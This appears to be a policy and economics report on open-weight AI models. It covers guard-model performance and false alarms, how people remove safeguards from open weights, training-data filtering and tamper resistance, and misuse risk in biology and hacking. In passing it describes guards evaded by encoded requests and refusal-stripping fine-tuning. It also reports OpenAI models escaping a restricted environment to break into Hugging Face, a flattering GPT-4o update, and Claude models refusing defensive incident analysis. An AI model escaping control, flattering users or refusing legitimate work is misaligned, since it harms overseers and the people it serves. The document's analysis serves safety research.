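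A guard that works in one language may work less well in another. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper about a competing guard, compares how well fifteen guards detect the same 4,417 attacks in English and Russian. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 66% of the English attacks and 53% of the Russian ones, while Nvidia's guard caught 85% and 87%. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. For example, Astroware trained a second version of its guard, for 17 languages, on PolyGuardMix, a public collection of about a million labelled conversations.

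Outsiders contribute most through shared data of this kind. Universities and research institutes made many of the standard test sets. One of the newest, TRACE, comes from a Saudi university and the oil company Aramco, with funding from university grants and a gift from Google. Developers also use public data. Open text collections supplied 45.2 million of the 54.1 million examples used to build Shieldstral.

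### Who makes the guard models

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models in *TRACE*. At least 14 came from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or Alibaba, all of which also publish general-purpose models. Mistral and IBM, which makes the Granite Guardian models, also publish both kinds. The 18 are only a selection, but they suggest that developers of general-purpose models are the main suppliers of guard models, while outsiders mostly contribute test data, adaptations and smaller competitors.

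Those competitors often start from a developer's weights. Astroware built its English guard on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the research institute Ai2 built its WildGuard on a Mistral model. Even Nvidia based its guard on Meta's Llama 3.1. An open-weight release therefore gives outsiders both a model that needs guarding and a base for building guards. A guard that reads only text can screen any model's requests and answers, including those of a model from a different family, so a good guard does little to tie a company to one developer's models.

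Developers do not always publish their best guards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of a private tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the private and open versions on a hard internal test that requires a guard to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The private tool succeeded 52.2% of the time and the larger open model 46.3%. They did about equally well on an older public test. OpenAI also says that a conventional guard trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat the open model.

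Developers also pay for some of the outside work. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a $27 million nonprofit, in February 2025, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. ROOST aims to build free moderation software, policy templates and test data so that smaller platforms don't have to make their own. It helped OpenAI test gpt-oss-safeguard and write its documentation, and it runs a community where people share their experience with such models. ROOST is independent of any one developer, but it is not much like the outside businesses that grew up around the PC.

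### How much harm guards catch

Wu and colleagues scored each guard by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts it catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard that catches 90% of harmful texts and whose alarms are correct 80% of the time scores about 85 out of 100. The table shows results for eight of the 18 guards.

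| Guard model | Maker | F1 on requests | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | Academic researchers | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba | 88.4 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Alibaba | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | OpenAI | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | Ai2 | 86.4 | 69.9 |
| Nemotron guard 8B | Nvidia | 86.0 | 80.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Google | 60.5 | 57.9 |

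PolyGuard, made by academic researchers, was the best guard for requests, so a large company's resources are not essential to building a good one. It missed 9.6% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. The two weakest guards in the table were Llama Guard 4, which missed too much harmful content, and ShieldGemma, which blocked too much safe content. Even PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard did badly when attackers disguised requests by encoding them, and their scores on answers fell to about 30 and 35.

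Three other AI models supplied most of the labels for this test by majority vote, so the scores partly measure how well a guard agrees with those models. Companies also define harm differently. For example, ShieldGemma covers four kinds of harm, while the test covers nine.

A high overall score can also exaggerate how much protection a guard adds, because the main model would have refused some of the caught requests anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven monitors, including four guard models, to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless requests. Each monitor was 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a harmful request that the main model refused as one it answered. Adding a second monitor helped little, because the monitors tended to miss the same requests. Guards probably add more protection to a model with weak safety training, because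 it answers many harmful requests that a guard can easily recognise.

Karne also showed that outsiders can train an open guard model to catch more harmful exchanges. After further training, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the harmful requests that a model had answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged more harmless text.

### False alarms

Reported false-alarm rates vary even more than detection rates. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. In one *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* test, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 24% of safe inputs. The rate depends largely on whether the harmless texts are ordinary questions or ones that only sound dangerous.

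Granite Guardian 3.3 had a much higher rate, flagging 54.9% of 532 supposedly harmless texts in a comparison reported in *Semalith v1.4* (2026), a paper by the makers of a competing guard. Semalith itself flagged 47.4% of the same texts. Since two different guards each flagged about half of the texts, some of the "harmless" labels may be wrong. Granite Guardian did better than Semalith on several sets of plainly harmful requests.

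Real traffic is a better guide to what a company would experience. *PGuard* (2026) reports that different versions of its guard blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text requests on average, and that two versions of Qwen3Guard blocked more. Because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, even these rates can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of the harmful requests and blocks 4% of the others will stop 900 harmful requests and 39,960 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

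A company can block fewer harmless requests if it accepts that more harmful ones will get through. A homework service for children might keep the strict setting, but a tool for security researchers would quickly lose customers with it because their ordinary questions sound dangerous.

### Who pays for protection

Most of the guards in these tests are free to download, but running them costs money. OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning in some recent launches. If an inference provider charged $1 per million tokens and spent $0.90 on computing to serve them, adding safety checks that took up 16% of its total computing would raise its cost to about $1.07, so it would lose money unless it raised its price.

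Small guards add much less delay. HaloGuard adds 0.37 milliseconds per token when one Nvidia H100 chip checks 64 answers at once, or about a fifth of a second over a 500-token answer. Larger guards can be slower. In the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* comparison, the median delay was 86 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4 and 243 milliseconds for Nvidia's guard. OpenAI reduces computing by using a small, fast classifier to select the texts that Safety Reasoner should examine.

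Inference providers could protect open-weight models in many of the ways developers protect closed ones, such as screening requests, looking for patterns of misuse and closing accounts. But a provider that adds strict checks may lose customers to a faster or cheaper one that does not. Providers also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers.

A company that offers a chatbot to the public has a stronger reason to pay for checks, because an offensive or dangerous answer could embarrass it, drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. It has less reason to pay for protection against answers that could cause rare but serious harm to strangers, such as help with a weapon, unless a court or regulator would hold it responsible. It will therefore tend to spend according to its own risks rather than the total harm its chatbot could do.

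Guard models differ from antivirus software in who can install them. PC owners bought antivirus products to protect their own machines, and the products worked even though virus writers never used them. A guard model has to run alongside the model that might cause harm. Someone who downloads a model to commit fraud, for example, will not install a guard, and the victim cannot install it for them. Victims can still defend themselves in other ways, such as with better spam filters, but these belong to a different market.

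Guard makers are also less able to earn regular income than antivirus firms, which sold yearly subscriptions. Guards need updating too, and Astroware attacks its own every week to find weaknesses. But anyone can keep using a guard they have already downloaded, and a company using gpt-oss-safeguard can respond to a new problem by rewriting its policy. Free guards from large developers also limit what a new maker can charge for a similar product.

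It is unclear how many companies use guards. Lenin and colleagues write that most AI products in commercial use now have guards on both sides of the model, but they give no figures, and they make guards themselves. Download counts would not show how many companies use guards, since researchers download them for testing and a large company needs only one copy. The complaints about security and compliance in Mozilla's survey suggest a need for protection but don't show how many companies have added it.

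### Do developers absorb the valuable safeguards?

The sixth prediction was that developers would build or buy the outside products that earn the most or that determine whether customers choose their model. Safeguards can affect that choice, because a bank is unlikely to choose a model that might insult its customers or give them illegal advice.

Developers of closed models fit the prediction well. OpenAI and Meta build their main safeguards into the service themselves. Anthropic does the same with its Constitutional Classifiers, which score an answer as the model writes it and stop it if necessary. Lenin and colleagues note that the weights of these classifiers are not public. An outside firm can still screen its own customers' prompts to a closed model and the answers they receive, but it cannot replace the developer's checks.

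Developers of open-weight models released their own safeguards before an outside market for them had developed. Meta published the first Llama Guard in December 2023, five months after Llama 2, whereas Microsoft took about 25 years to build full antivirus protection into Windows. Model developers had more reason to hurry, because people tend to blame a model for its harmful answers but saw a PC virus as the work of whoever wrote it.

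Giving guards away also follows the logic of cheap complements, since a free guard makes an open-weight model easier for a business to adopt. A free guard can also advertise a developer's other products. Mistral says in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) that it built the guard on Forge, its platform for training custom models. Mistral earns nothing from licences for the guard, but it may gain customers for Forge.

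Cloud companies also sell safeguards. Amazon offers filtering through Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft through Azure AI Content Safety, and both work with other developers' models. These companies already have the customer's data, contract and payment details, so they can add safety checks more easily than a start-up can sell them separately.

But security companies, rather than model developers, bought several of the best-known independent firms. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in 2024. The following year, Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. All three buyers sell protection for a company's whole network and are adding AI to what they cover.

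The prediction therefore holds for safeguards that a developer can build into its own service, but only partly for those that businesses buy separately. Many companies use models from several developers and want one set of rules for all of them, which gives a neutral supplier an advantage that Meta or OpenAI would find hard to match. It is hard to say which group of safeguards is worth more without sales figures for AI security products. The prediction will be weakened if most spending goes to security companies and stays there while developers' free guards improve.

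## Who removes safeguards, and can developers prevent it?

Some people who download an open-weight model want fewer safeguards. Developers train safeguards into a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards by altering the model, much as some console owners modified their machines.

### How many altered models are public

Researchers look for these models mainly on Hugging Face, where many uploaders advertise the missing safeguards in a model's name or description. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for words these uploaders use and found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) by September 2025. They made up less than half a percent of the models on the site and had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than one popular Qwen model.

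The search also used words for role-play, so it probably included some models whose safeguards nobody had altered. Sokhansanj therefore tested 50 unsafe prompts on 20 of the models and on five unaltered ones. The altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%.

Lin, Li and colleagues (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025) used a method that depends less on names. They mapped the links between 17,104 models and the datasets behind them, then trained a program to infer from known cases which other models lacked safeguards. The program identified 11,598, and all 84 that they checked at random lacked safeguards. But this total includes models that never had safeguards, such as an early Mistral model with more than 19 million downloads, so it overstates how many models people have altered to remove safeguards.

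*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a more recent count by the AI security company 10a Labs, separates new alterations from copies. It lists 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies from January 2024 to early March 2026. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month afterward, when software had automated much of the work.

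The number of altered models has probably kept growing. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models of one common altered type, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 for July, but used a somewhat broader set of labels.

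People mostly alter models that are already popular. Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the altered models in 10a Labs' data. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new altered uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share then settled at around half. Builders in general also moved from Llama to Qwen over the same period, and 10a Labs attributes the change to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models.

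About 41% of the altered models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The open-weight models closest to the frontier are hundreds of times larger, although a well-funded group could rent computers to run them.

### Who makes them and why

Many people alter models, but a few accounts distribute most of the copies. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original altered model, and 61% of them had published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked. Some of these accounts compress every kind of model, and altered models made up only 6% of the output of one of the three largest copiers.

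The makers and users give varied reasons:

- Security researchers use altered models to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots, according to experts who spoke to NPR.
- Some users are tired of chatbots that refuse harmless questions.
- Others want fiction or role-play, often sexual, that the original model would not write.
- A developer of software for removing safeguards objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, and told NPR that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.
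- Some want help with crimes. In a pro-ISIS chat room, one person claimed to have used such a model to research explosives for an attack.

It is hard to tell how common each motive is, because the models run on private computers. The best evidence comes from published software. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended altered models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots. Published code does not show how many people use it, and criminals have good reason to keep their best tools private.

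Some businesses make money from altered models. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model, and hobbyists then made 73 copies of it. Lin and colleagues describe a companion service with more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. But Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025, so large inference providers seem to have little interest in offering altered models. Most people who alter models therefore resemble the unpaid contributors who make other derivatives, and the prediction that outsiders go where they can earn money explains little of what they do.

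### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information it has learned. Filtering the training data aims to keep the model from learning that information, so that someone who removes the refusals can get little of it from the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. This review used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

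On one form of the test, the filtered models scored no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, in up to 10,000 steps (a step is one small update to the weights). The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless text quickly eroded the added safeguards but didn't weaken the filtered models' resistance. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could therefore weaken an added safeguard without meaning to.

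However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt. Adding another kind of safeguard helped, but no combination held up when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the model and supplied the information. They point out that a person who already has the right document may not need the model to read it. Their test used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The retraining took only two chips and about 17 hours, so the test does not show how a filtered model would hold up against someone with a much larger budget.

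Filtering appears to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. If the trend continues, filtering would be very effective on frontier models, but Kimi K3 is more than 1,500 times the size of that model, so the trend may not hold at that scale.

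A milder form of filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI removed some hazardous biological text and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests.

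In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from such results that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of technical knowledge. It works less well against general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn almost anywhere. Removing a whole field also makes the model less useful to people who work in it, so a developer that wants biologists as customers has a reason to filter lightly.

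### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than biology knowledge, because much of what is needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data before the open release. The table shows scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

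| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do, and it succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's.

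The effect was probably small partly because Moonshot started from a finished model. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot could leave material out of that later training but could not undo what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, since K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. The scores also don't show how easily further training could restore the lost ability.

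### Training that resists alteration

Another approach is to train a finished model so that later attempts to change its behaviour fail or take much longer. Designers often report that these defences withstand thousands of harmful training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers test the defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. This is partly because designers tend to train a model against a narrow range of attacks, while an attacker can choose any. Defences that last longer often make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

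*TamperBench* (2026) ran the same tests on models and defences to make these comparisons fairer, and found that current defences of this kind largely failed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which examines whether filtering also works for models of biology, similarly summarises earlier research as showing that people can undo most safeguards with negligible computing power but need far more to reverse filtering.

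No defence can stop someone with enough data and computing power, so the practical aim is to make altering a model too much trouble. Casper and colleagues doubt that even this is possible yet, because thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but they are unsure about that too.

Nintendo's lockout chip also worked mainly by making unlicensed games more trouble than getting a licence, a choice each publisher had to weigh for itself. With AI models, one person can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else, so a defence has to deter the most determined person rather than the average one.

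### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

A developer can also test before release how dangerous its model could become if others modified it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, then made copies of the model that were as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not publish these copies.

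The researchers nearly eliminated refusals without making the model less capable. In biology, the modified copy beat OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. On average, it did about as well as o3 in tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. It improved little at hacking, mostly because it still made general mistakes such as mismanaging its time.

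According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that neither copy reached the level it calls "High". In biology, a model at that level could meaningfully help novices create a known threat. OpenAI also expected the release to add little to what open models could do in biology, since others already did about as well on most tests.

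These results were a reasonable basis for the decision in 2025, but OpenAI was judging its own product. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get further. But they compared the worsened copy of gpt-oss with other companies' models that had not been worsened, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little. The same problem affects Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek, because K3 had solved only a third of the hacking tasks and both newer models solved more than four-fifths.

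Few developers seem to run such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. A developer may decide to keep the weights private because of the results, but testing does not itself protect the model.

They also suggest releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch for misuse while it still controls the model. Developers that sell access before publishing weights already have some time to do this. But Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights within twelve days of launch, which leaves little time to study misuse, and someone with bad intentions could wait for the weights.

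### What hosting sites and licences can still do

Hugging Face can remove a model or restrict who may download it, but according to Lin and colleagues, it acts on altered models only when users report them. Stokel-Walker found in November 2026 that the site had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others. In *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, Moon (2026) describes a similar problem with models that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The site hosts millions of models, so checking each one would be slow and expensive, and a model's name or description may not reveal what it does.

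Bad games reduce a console maker's income from good ones, but a harmful model on Hugging Face probably does little to discourage people from downloading others. The site therefore has less to gain from strict checks than a console maker does. Nvidia, which has bought Hugging Face, sells more chips when people run more models of any kind. But it also has a reputation to protect, and pressure from governments or customers could matter more than the effect on downloads.

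10a Labs argues that acting against the few large copiers would reduce supply more than acting against the many original makers. Altered models would then be harder to find and less convenient to use, which may be enough to deter casual users. But many ordinary compressed models would also be removed unless Hugging Face separated them from the altered ones, and other people could take over the copying. One of the three largest copiers has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs says further copies remain in circulation. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the altered models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other sites.

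Licences give a developer grounds to sue or to ask a site to remove a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences with acceptable-use rules have been gaining share of downloads from more permissive ones, but many people ignore them. Lin and colleagues studied web applications and estimate that at least 25.5% of the unsafeguarded open models behind them were used in breach of their licences. A developer can realistically pursue only businesses that advertise and take payments. Researchers are working on ways to identify a model's origin from its weights, which could help when whoever modified the model has hidden its origin.

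All of these measures work only if someone sees the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its closed models, after finding that it flattered users excessively. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Someone who keeps an altered model on a private computer no longer needs a hosting site, and the developer cannot know that the copy exists or that its owner has broken the licence.

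## How does the risk of misuse change the comparison?

In late September 2026, someone broke into several South Korean banks with the help of AI agents. The attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the security firm CrowdStrike concluded the attacker had mainly used DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash to run ARTEX, a Chinese tool that probes networks for weaknesses.

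The banks' customers had never dealt with DeepSeek, so they could not punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Console makers rarely harmed people who were not their customers. Nintendo acted as a private regulator because bad games reduced its income from good ones. DeepSeek's users want a cheap model that works, and few of them will leave because a criminal also used it.

Platform theory explains when a technology's owner profits from opening it. If most of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders, the theory can correctly predict which developers publish weights but give no guidance on whether they should.

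### When publishing pays but does more harm than good

Suppose a developer would gain 40 from publishing a model, in arbitrary units, and the release would cause other people an expected harm of 70. (Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added together.) A share s of the harm returns to the developer, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. The developer publishes if

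40 > 70 × s

which means that s must be below about 0.57. Society also has to count what other users gain. If they gain 50, the total is 40 + 50 − 70 = 20, and the release is worthwhile. If they gain 20, the total is −10. The share s does not enter these sums because it only changes who bears the harm.

| Share of harm that returns to the developer | Developer's net gain from publishing | Decision | Result for society if users gain 50 | Result for society if users gain 20 |
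|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | Publish | 20 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | Publish | 20 | −10 |
| 0.6 | −2 | Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −30 | Withhold | 0 | 0 |

No value of s produces the right decision in both cases. A law that made the developer pay for all the harm would prevent both the bad release and the good one, because people who download free weights keep what they gain from them. A closed developer collects part of its users' gains through fees. If it could collect all of them and were fully liable, it would compare 90 or 60 with the harm of 70 and make the right decision in both cases.

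Nobody has measured s for a real developer. It is probably small when anyone can download the developer's weights anonymously, because a victim would have to find out which model the attacker used, show that the model made a difference, and then perhaps sue in a foreign court.

### What changes when nobody can take a model back

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. This crude measure worked, but neither the company nor the government could have done anything similar if Anthropic had published the weights.

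The same episode shows why some customers prefer open weights. A company that had built its product on Fable 5 lost its model overnight, which would not have happened if it had been running an open-weight model on its own computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this reliability among the benefits of open weights, but also warns that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

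Waiting is valuable because publishing a model's weights can't be undone. Suppose the expected harm of 70 is the average of two equally likely possibilities, a harm of 20 and a harm of 120. If users gain 50, publishing the model immediately gives society either 70 or −30, which averages 20. If the developer instead sells access through an API first, learns how harmful the model is, and publishes the weights only if the harm is low, society gets 70 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 35. Waiting is therefore worth up to 15, minus any losses from the delay and from misuse during it, even though immediate publication was also worthwhile.

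If users gain only 20, publishing immediately gives −10 on average, while waiting gives 20. A release that looks harmful today may turn out to be a good idea once people know more.

The risk of misuse favours a closed leader followed by open laggards. By the time a laggard publishes its weights, people have had months to see what criminals do with closed models of similar ability. AI Frontiers, which opposes holding open models back, agrees that the risks of models behind the frontier are better understood than those of models at it. However, if criminals wait for the weights instead of using closed models, those months can make a model look safer than it is.

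### PCs spread harm to strangers too

Defenders of open models can reply that PC viruses and worms also harmed strangers, yet no government required approval for PC programs, and few people would now say that one should have. Antivirus firms and eventually Microsoft reduced the damage without closing the platform.

The PC is a better comparison than the game console, and it is a good answer to the claim that a general-purpose technology must be closed because it can harm people other than its users. But PC owners wanted protection, while a criminal has no reason to choose a safer model.

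The PC precedent fits better when victims can protect themselves. A bank can repair its software and monitor its network, whichever model the attacker uses. People can do much less to protect themselves against a new biological virus, or against someone who makes sexual images of them.

AI Frontiers extends this argument to other businesses. Payment companies can block suspicious transactions, and firms that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests. Safeguards inside the model are therefore one layer among several, and losing them matters less where the other layers are strong. The Korean banks' other layers were weak. Lee reports that the chairman of the country's Financial Services Commission admitted that its response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

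### Whether open models help defenders more than attackers

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped OpenAI's restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. It then used a compressed version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the case to argue that a closed model's safeguards can weaken security. The models that broke in were also closed, so keeping their weights private had not protected Hugging Face.

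A closed developer can deal with such refusals by giving approved defenders fuller access. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected organisations before anyone had published a comparable model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with open models. Their example supports giving defenders a head start, but a small hospital or software project is less likely to be approved than a large company.

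Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that many kinds of safety research require model weights, that a closed model's filters can prevent some studies altogether, and that nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model once its developer has retired it. They add that many products depending on one model may all fail in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, as saying that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

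Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts many of these benefits but doubts that broad access generally favours defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when all goes well. In computing, a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it. Each side could therefore be right about a different field, and a single rule for all open-weight models would fit neither field well.

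### Measuring the risk a release adds

Someone who wants to misuse a model has other options, including search engines, older open-weight models and closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
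3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out important steps. An incomplete study could still be right about the danger, but it had not shown that open models made things worse. In their own use of the test, they judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, and considerable risk in the production of sexual images of real people without their consent. Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that favour open models, although the finding about images does little to help those employers.

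In the worked example, suppose attackers could already do 60 of the 70 units of harm with another model. The new release then adds only 10 units of harm, so society gains even if other users benefit by just 20. But if the other model also gives those users most of what they want, they gain less than 20 from the new one.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. The result also depends on what a new model is compared with. OpenAI's researchers warned after testing gpt-oss that each release can add little risk to the one before it while the total risk keeps growing. A government that wants to control the total has to compare new models with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest rival.

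### What a laboratory trial found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

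Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded in growing cells, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

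The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts had expected far more people to finish, 27% with AI and 12% without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners mostly lacked practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

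AI helped beginners much more with work they could do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the people using them. The two studies are consistent if AI supplies knowledge that used to require training but does not yet supply laboratory skill.

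Neither study compared open models with closed ones. The models in the laboratory trial were closed, but their safety filters were off, so the results are a fair guide to what an altered open-weight model of the same ability could do. Open-weight models have since become more capable than those in the trial. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released in December 2025, months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their result is a reason to doubt confident claims about 2025 models, but it provides little evidence about the models people can download now.

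### What newer models changed in hacking

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. That part of their assessment is now out of date, as government tests show. In these tests, models try to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, published a month later, reached step 17 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. No one was defending the simulated network, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

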